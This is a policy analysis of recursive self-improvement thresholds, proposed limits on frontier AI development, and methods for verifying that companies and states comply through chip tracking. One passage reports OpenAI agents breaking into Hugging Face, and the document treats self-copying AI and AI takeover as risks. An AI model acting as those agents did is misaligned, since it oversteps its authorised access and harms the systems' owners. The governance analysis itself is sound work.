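Another kind of threshold depends on whether a person approved the change, rather than on its speed. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, adopted one in Beijing in 2024. Field and colleagues quote it as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The full statement covers any system able to do this, whether or not it has done so. It also requires human assistance as well as approval, and applies to the creation of new AI systems with similar or greater abilities.

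The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

An inspector could check a company's records for approval without needing a baseline. But the lines don't specify how much one approval can cover. An engineer might approve each change to a training program, or approve a month of work by a thousand agents with one signature. Both satisfy the Beijing wording, but only the first gives the engineer much control. A company could also double its pace while people approved every step.

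The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to find a more precise threshold. When it launched its project with an $875,000 grant, it noted that there were "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* sets out a plan to work with developers, evaluators and governments on thresholds and on steps for escalating a response.

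Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* opens the project's series by asking how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model can be routine in one set-up and dangerous in another. It is routine automation when an agent speeds up a training program and an engineer decides whether to use the result. But if agents choose the experiments, change the training method and start the next run, and the resulting model takes over their work, the loop is closed, even if the model's test scores are the same and progress is no faster yet.

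Permission lists would help an inspector tell these set-ups apart. Most companies are probably between them, though, and may hand decisions to AI one at a time. A useful rule would therefore have to name the decisions that people must keep making. Starting a large training run and changing how the company monitors its agents seem good candidates.

### One measurement, ten thresholds

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The table applies each threshold to that estimate, using OpenAI's rules as if they covered Anthropic. Where a speed-up alone can't show whether a threshold has been met, the table lists the other evidence needed.

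| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations in training | The speed-up can't tell | The developer's compute records would settle it |
| Time horizon of two months | Undecided | A speed-up doesn't give a level, and the tests are too short |
| AI leads half of research | No | Anthropic's own figure is 26% |
| OpenAI's High | Probably | Even a speed-up of 1.5 suggests much faster researchers |
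| OpenAI's Critical, by speed | No | It requires 5, and the interval ends at 2.8 |
| Anthropic's full substitution for researchers | No | Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close |
| Observed doubling of the fastest earlier rate | Undecided | The interval includes 2 |
| Observed doubling of the rate expected without AI | Probably not | The estimate is about 1.6 |
| Anthropic's expected doubling | Yes, according to Anthropic | The forecasts are not public |
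| Improvement without human approval | The speed-up can't tell | An inspector would need records of who approved what |

By Greenblatt's formula, progress 1.5 times as fast implies that researchers work about twice as fast, if AI caused all of the gain. Giving each researcher one good assistant might have roughly that effect, so OpenAI's High level has probably been crossed. Its Critical level is still far off, because it requires a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 to take four, and at Anthropic's new pace it would take between seven and 13.

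Anthropic's observed doubling is the difficult case. If the interval describes the likely values around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. But the policy also compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. If the total speed-up is s and AI accounts for a share q of the increase, the speed-up on that comparison is

s / (1 + (1 − q)(s − 1)).

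With s at 1.9 and METR's guess of 80% for q, the result is about 1.6, and the interval becomes 1.4 to 2.1. The total speed-up would have to reach about 2.7 for this comparison to show a doubling. A rule that depends on a guess like METR's will often be open to dispute.

Policymakers can reduce disputes by deciding in advance what to do when an interval includes the threshold. Anthropic has crossed the threshold under a cautious rule, which applies as soon as the top of the interval reaches 2, but not under a rule that applies only once the bottom does. With this much uncertainty, the cautious rule takes effect at a best estimate of about 1.4 and the other at about 2.5, so the choice between them matters more than whether the threshold is 1.8 or 2.2.

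The rule also has to specify in advance which data to use. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added, and METR's figure for all developers was 1.4. A company that could choose among such figures after seeing them could nearly always find one on the side of the limit it preferred.

### Whether a fixed line drifts from the danger

A threshold measures a proxy for a danger, and the proxy does not always track the danger. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the ability, at that level, justified the safeguards. A law containing the original threshold would have imposed burdens for little benefit until legislators amended it.

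A threshold can also fail to detect danger. Suppose easy discoveries run out and the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it steady. Under Anthropic's July wording, this would not cross the threshold, even though the company may have handed much of its research to systems its staff barely understand. The wording is reasonable for detecting the start of runaway improvement, but a regulator worried about human oversight would need another measure.

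This is a good objection to relying on one number, but without any threshold the company decides case by case, usually when it has a finished model and a reason to release it. Several imperfect indicators can work better than one, depending on how they are combined. Suppose three indicators each independently detect 60% of dangerous cases and give a false alarm in 10% of safe ones. Acting on any one of them catches 94% of the dangerous cases but also disrupts 27% of the safe ones. Waiting for at least two catches only 65% of the dangerous cases, but reduces false alarms to about 3% of the safe ones.

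It therefore makes sense to let one indicator trigger a closer look and require two for a burdensome limit. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards. For instance, an outside review could start when the best estimate of the speed-up reached 1.5, well before anyone had to decide whether it had reached 2.

The indicators have to be reasonably independent for this to work. Staff surveys, code counts and internal benchmark scores all come from the same company, so one mistake or motive could distort them all. An outside test or an inspection of permission lists would add more than another staff survey. Regulators will also have to revise the lines as models change. To stop a company from moving a line it is about to reach, they could require it to publish the reasons for each change and apply the change only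 to models whose training has not begun.

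## Choosing limits on development and deployment

A threshold is useful only if crossing it leads to a limit. Twenty days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. He also proposed limits that Congress could impose on every frontier company. Others have proposed much stricter limits, up to a ban on superintelligence.

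### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

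He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, as current models can. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: evaluators working inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

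On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators inside each company get roughly the access of an employee.
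4. A new, significantly more capable model may not help to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
5. The government can block the training or use of models whose capabilities have outgrown their safety and security.

He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from capabilities work to safety work. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it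 will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

### Seven kinds of limit

The table runs roughly from the lightest limit to the heaviest, though a long waiting period could cost more than a short pause.

| Limit | What it restrains | What it costs | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Sale of a new model | Some weeks of sales | Keep using the model internally |
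| Rules for internal deployment | Staff use of an unreleased model | Slower work of every kind | Pass off ordinary use as safety testing |
| Waiting period before AI research | Use of a new model to build its successor | Research with a somewhat older model | Make many small upgrades and call none of them new |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments, training and research agents | Slower gains in capability | Label the work as safety research, or pay another firm to do it |
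| Licensing | Training or use without a permit | Delay, and an advantage for firms with big legal teams | Split a project into unlicensed parts, or move it abroad |
| Conditional pause | All work on more capable models | Some or all of a company's lead | Save up data and ideas for the restart |
| Ban on superintelligence until conditions are met | Work likely to lead to AI far beyond human ability | The benefits of such AI, perhaps for decades | Run a secret project, or deny that a system counts |

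Testing a new model before release protects customers and the public, but during testing the company could use the model to build the next one.

Rules for internal deployment close that gap. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each new version. For a fixed period afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to find.

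Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would compare each version with the last model to complete its wait, so a series of small upgrades would eventually trigger a new wait. An auditor could let a company release a version early in an emergency, for instance if the company needed it to stop a harmful model already in use.

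The length of the wait determines what assessors can do. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which just fits into Anthropic's 14-day wait. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic would not fit into 60 days but would fit into 90.

### What two weeks or six weeks can buy

If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8% in 14 days and about 27% in six weeks. A company would lose that much growth only if all its progress stopped, and neither of Anthropic's delays stops all progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later the main milestones would arrive.

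| Measure | Growth in time horizon over that period | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 27% | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 8% | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 41% to 67% | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

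The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because research continues during it. Staff and agents can still run experiments, find better training methods and improve existing models. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned since November, so the company recovers most of the lost time. A loss of two and a half days corresponds to about 1.4% of time horizon, not 27%. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

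A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so each delay also pushes back the generations that follow. But researchers can keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only a little worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate a takeoff from extreme capabilities. If all work stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for the continued research and find a delay of 37 days. Both figures are far below the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

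Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's. The model also did not predict the recent speed-up, and the project wants a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does. But the main reasoning does not depend on the model's details. Delaying one input to research delays the result by less if people can keep working with the other inputs.

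Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how far the delay set Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland was estimating how much time it gave everyone else, so both could be right. The delay could also be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to make the next model much harder to steal, since that benefit does not depend on postponing anything.

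In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a longer wait, allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would restrict companies more the faster AI improves. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, the newest models could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the permitted models could. If it doubles every two months, they could complete tasks about 23 times as long. Because the rule would restrict companies little if progress were slow, people who doubt that explosive progress is coming have less reason to oppose it.

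### Capping research compute

A cap limits the share of a company's compute that it may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Under the proposal, the company would move most of its research compute to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to set up something more durable.

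Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% would leave it with 23% of its former compute. With the same amount of labour, progress would run at about half its old speed, putting it about a year behind after two years. The cap would also cover the chips that run AI researchers, so the slowdown could be greater.

However, a percentage cap allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it in about two years would roughly equal 64% of it today. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

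The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. A better way to make a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving up to 25% of compute for safety research and requiring companies to publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used this share for capabilities research would then give its discoveries to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

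Companies could also get around a cap through their customers. An outside firm might use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back, or the company might train on records of its customers' work. The AI Futures Project would ban both. More generally, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) warns that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

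Regulators could make room for safety research without slowing capabilities research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the model, this lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Among the rules he tested, cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

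The numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how much extra compute can improve safety and how much service customers will give up. If safety research is limited by a shortage of good ideas or by the time people need to understand results, extra chips will help less than he assumes and extra time will help more. His result is still a reason not to judge a limit only by how long it delays AI.

A cap on compute for AI R&D slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment has more effect as AI takes over more of the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but they would combine the two if politics allowed.

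### Licences and risk ceilings

Licensing requires a company to show that a project is safe enough before it can start. Under the blocking power that Amodei proposes, the company can usually go ahead unless the government objects. The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, because a licensing authority can then refuse permission, while an agency that has to prove danger will struggle to block anything.

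Lifland supports the blocking power, but he doubts that officials could avoid making contested judgements, given the state of risk assessment. A licensing authority would face the same problem, and its mistakes would more often delay safe models.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule works like a licence that a company keeps only while its risk stays below a ceiling. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that the company's work will cause an irreversible disaster, and the government might require less than 1% a month. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 17 months would together have about a 40% chance of causing such a disaster. The project chose the 1% limit as an example of what America might achieve alone, starting from a 75% risk at full speed, and acknowledges that it is enormously high by the standards of aviation.

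A ceiling on risk would reward companies for choosing safer designs, which a cap on compute does not. But assessors can't yet measure risk precisely enough to enforce such a ceiling, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder with a cap on compute, which applies the same limit to every company.

### Pauses and a ban on superintelligence

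A pause could be simple to start. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop frontier training but let them keep earning money. It regards this as a stopgap, because people could still improve algorithms and might save up data for the restart. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors several layers of limits on research compute over a pause.

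One company could also pause alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's argument against such pauses, describes a company that stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if others do not follow. Irving argues that companies that promised to stop once their rivals did would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what those rivals were doing, which companies rarely do. A company that stops first can define the pause to suit its own teams, and others can see that the company is serious.

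The strictest proposed limits have no fixed end date. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign it. According to Brakel, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, thinks companies should limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until research has made it safe.

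Such a ban would not affect most existing uses of AI, but it needs a practical boundary because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and forbid some kinds of research. Someone would also have to judge whether the conditions for lifting a ban had been met. If "consensus" means agreement among nearly all experts, a few determined sceptics could keep the ban in place for decades. If it means a simple majority, the ban might end while many experts still expected disaster.

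### Limits already in law

Three laws matter most for frontier companies, and none of them imposes a waiting period, a cap on research compute or a pause.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, so a model used only for the company's own research can fall outside it. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so it covers some internal work on models that a company intends to sell.

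California's SB 53 deals with internal deployment more directly. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. But each company writes its own framework, and the law does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 1/80,000 of the $81 billion that Anthropic's November share sale brought in, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

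New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires companies to have a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. All three laws should give governments better information, but a company that discloses its risks and follows its own framework can still let a new model work on its successor the day training ends.

### Rivals who don't slow down

The most common objection to any of these limits is that careful companies would slow down while careless ones, or China, caught up. This objection applies more to voluntary limits than to a law that covers every American company, but such a law cannot bind Chinese companies.

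The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and algorithms. A slowdown in America would therefore slow China too. The project also argues that racing is less useful than it looks while foreign spies can still steal American models.

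*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important advantage is in chips, since the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used 15% of their compute for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 64%, the Americans would still have about twice as much research compute. But if three American companies split their country's compute equally and China pooled its compute in one project, that project would have about 40% more research compute than any one of the American companies. A cap would then be much riskier unless the American companies could work together.

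Based on these figures, the United States could probably pause alone for a few months without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then slowly. Amodei thinks a pause would be a mistake. They disagree partly about the science. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, while Lifland expects that to take many years, far longer than the American lead would last.

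### Companies that write their own rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but objects to letting him set the pace. He argues that the September proposals all suited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. He also doubts that evaluators inside companies would stay independent, because AI companies could offer them far higher salaries. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines.

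The November essay partly answers him by proposing mandatory testing and a government power to block models. It doesn't address his point about Anthropic's own commitments. The 14-day wait is an experiment that Anthropic can end, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier enough to trigger it.

Rules may also protect the companies they are meant to restrain from competition. Testing and audits cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a newcomer. A cap on the share of compute that each company can use for research would also keep the largest companies ahead, because a company with three times as many chips could still do three times as much research. Exempting small developers would help newcomers without weakening the limits on the companies nearest the frontier.

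Brakel warns governments not to give AI companies a liability shield in return for accepting oversight. Amodei also opposes one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

Anthropic's lobbying had been less clear. In October, The Next Web reported that the company had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The final text of any bill will be better evidence of what the company wants than either essay.

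### The cost of waiting

Delay also does harm if advanced AI would cure diseases or make people richer. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* says that no one should lightly decide to slow down, and calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies.

Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and a catastrophe would eliminate all of those benefits. A one-year delay then forfeits 2% of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. The calculation leaves out how the loss from delay is distributed. It falls most heavily on people who would die during that year.

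It also assumes that development starts again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would destroy the investment behind current progress and might leave the benefits out of reach for a very long time. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this unlikely because people would not forget such a valuable technology, and considers too little regulation far more dangerous than too much.

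The investment argument is stronger against a full pause than against a cap, because under a cap companies could sell more of their compute to customers. Investors also seem able to tolerate a short delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. But investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

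## Verifying that companies and states comply

A government that limits its own AI companies will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to the same limits. In June Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Verification means checking that another party is keeping to agreed rules. States do not yet verify each other's AI work, but researchers have worked out how they could, and in 2026 some researchers were testing the methods.

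### From declaration to response

Most proposals start with chips. Baker and colleagues point out that other resources are harder to account for, since electricity has many other uses and a stored algorithm takes up almost no space. Chips also have a narrow supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

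Verification could then go as follows:

| Step | What it can prove | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Nothing alone, but it gives inspectors a claim to test | Factory or sales records list chips that nobody declared |
| Confirm the declaration | The declared chips are where their owner says | Some chips in a random sample are missing |
| Check what the chips are doing | Most of their time went on the declared work | Repeating part of the work gives a different result, or the chips use too much power |
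| Look for undeclared sites | No very large site is hidden | Satellite images, power records or an informant point to an unlisted site |
| Respond to doubts | An odd result has an innocent explanation | The owner delays, refuses access or changes its story |

Inspectors can check a chip declaration by examining a random sample of the chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 29,000 of them. If inspectors pick 100 at random from the register and ask to see each one, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They have to arrive before the owner can move the chips back, and the method can't find chips that were never on the register.

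Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In one method, the operator saves snapshots of a model during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same model. They then add up the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

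Even a small gap in these accounts can matter. If a site has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time, the remaining 5% could do 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

Honest sites will also look suspicious at times. If inspectors test 200 sites a month and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones, they will get about two false alarms a month. If one site is cheating and the test has an 80% chance of catching it, fewer than a third of the alarms will be real, so an agreement that treated every alarm as a violation would soon collapse.

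Baker and colleagues therefore suggest responding in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. Partial penalties would come last. A state that refuses to cooperate could be presumed guilty, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

### What physical access can replace

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a scenario in which the United States and China check each other's compliance and each is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. The paper works through three example policy goals, chosen to illustrate the available methods rather than as the best goals for an agreement. The table lists the main methods and, for some, the paper's estimate of how long they would take to prepare.

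| Goal | With inspectors on site | With more advanced technology |
|---|---|---|
| Locate AI chips | Count chips at declared sites and install cameras (under a year) | Chips that prove their own location (2 to 4 years) |
| Show that known chips are not doing a large training run | Read the code, or restrict the data links between groups of chips (under a year for the links) | Repeat samples of the work in a trusted data centre (1 to 5 years), or put a tamper-proof monitor beside each chip (2 to 5 years) |
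| Show that a model's evaluation is authentic | Watch the developer run the tests | Secure hardware that proves the tested model is the one in use (1 to 4 years) |

Scher and Thiergart mainly argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. A camera and a person with a list of serial numbers can replace a chip that reports its own location, and an inspector who reads the code can replace secure hardware that checks it. They conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they were willing to let inspectors in.

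That is a big condition, because code and model weights may be among a country's most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site, with little contact with home, until what they had seen was out of date, which might take months or a couple of years. Their claim is technically convincing, but negotiating such an arrangement would be harder than engineering it.

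Restricting data links requires giving inspectors much less access. Thousands of chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, while an answer to a customer may be a few kilobytes of text. An operator could therefore connect chips in groups of 128 or so, with only slow links between groups. The chips could still serve customers, and inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, and slow links would also hinder work with images and video.

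In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed on-chip metering of operations, proof of training and hardware off-switches in the research stage. Treaties would need these mechanisms most, so an agreement made soon would have to rely on physical access instead.

### Six layers of verification

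Baker and colleagues asked how states could avoid depending on a single method. They propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips keep a signed record of what they ran | Skilled attackers may break the security | Needs much more research |
| Off-chip network tap | A separate device copies data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Needs much more research |
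| Off-chip analog sensors | Meters measure power use and other signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the work | Small violations fit inside the margin of error | Needs much more research |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Could start soon |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
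| National intelligence activities | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | In use for other purposes |

On-chip features would show most clearly what a chip is doing, but they have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because inspectors can add them to existing chips and choose suppliers they trust, but inspectors might still need to install millions of them.

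The layers reinforce each other because the steps a cheat takes to evade one may be detected by another. A state that wanted to defeat on-chip security would need engineers to find or plant a flaw, and any of them might report it. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees could also become informants.

The six layers are not independent chances of catching a cheat. The three that depend on people all get weaker if a state uses a very small team, and taps and sensors work only on chips that somebody has found. Baker and colleagues also point out that a sensible cheat will choose the step where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, such a cheat would use a hidden site and face a 30% chance of being caught.

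### Sensors and chip tracking in 2026

Research on sensors has since moved on to measuring real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, presents recordings of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, inference (answering requests) and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contain bursts of training hidden within work the operator had declared as serving customers. Such data are valuable because, as Scher and Thiergart noted, earlier successes at identifying a chip's work from its power use had not involved anyone trying to fool the test.

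Inspectors might also find signs of AI training in a building's total power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second in an example from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Serving customers doesn't produce this rhythm. However, power equipment between the chips and the meter can filter out the frequencies around the rhythm without changing the rest of the signal, so inspectors would want to check that equipment.

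*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap that records everything entering and leaving a data centre. The design is meant to avoid one of the most awkward requirements of earlier designs, a processor that neither side suspects the other of tampering with. Inspectors would still need a way to tell whether the recorded traffic matched the declared work.

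Chip tracking is closer to use, mainly because the United States wants to stop smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes smuggling as large enough to undermine American export controls. One way to locate a chip is to send it a message from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer, unless they extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server.

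The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. In March, the industry association that Nvidia belongs to called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm Foster's account.

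In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, notes that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits as one way to comply. A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow enough chips to fill the racks for a day. Rehman is right that auditors should come at random or with very little notice.

Locating a chip with timing signals doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). To enforce the rule, officials have to find out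 who is behind each large customer account.

These rules serve American export policy and are not part of any agreement with China. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that they would let governments test methods that an international agreement might later need.

### Hiding a large training run

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI fell. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a declared site and governments could halt production of new chips, but neither measure would help against hidden chips.

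A rough calculation shows what a state would have to hide. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, that has to finish in 100 days. A chip like Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needs

10^26 / (100 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, or as much as 37,000 American homes.

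A state would struggle to hide a large amount of AI computing hardware in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. But detecting a building doesn't show what is inside it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data centres have no AI chips.

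The state could also split the run between six sites of about 7 megawatts each. This would make training less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat would accept an extra cost of about 30%. It could easily find the electricity, since a single naval reactor can produce tens of megawatts.

Getting the chips might be harder in the future, but it isn't now. The run needs only 0.14% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which is enough for at least several runs of this size.

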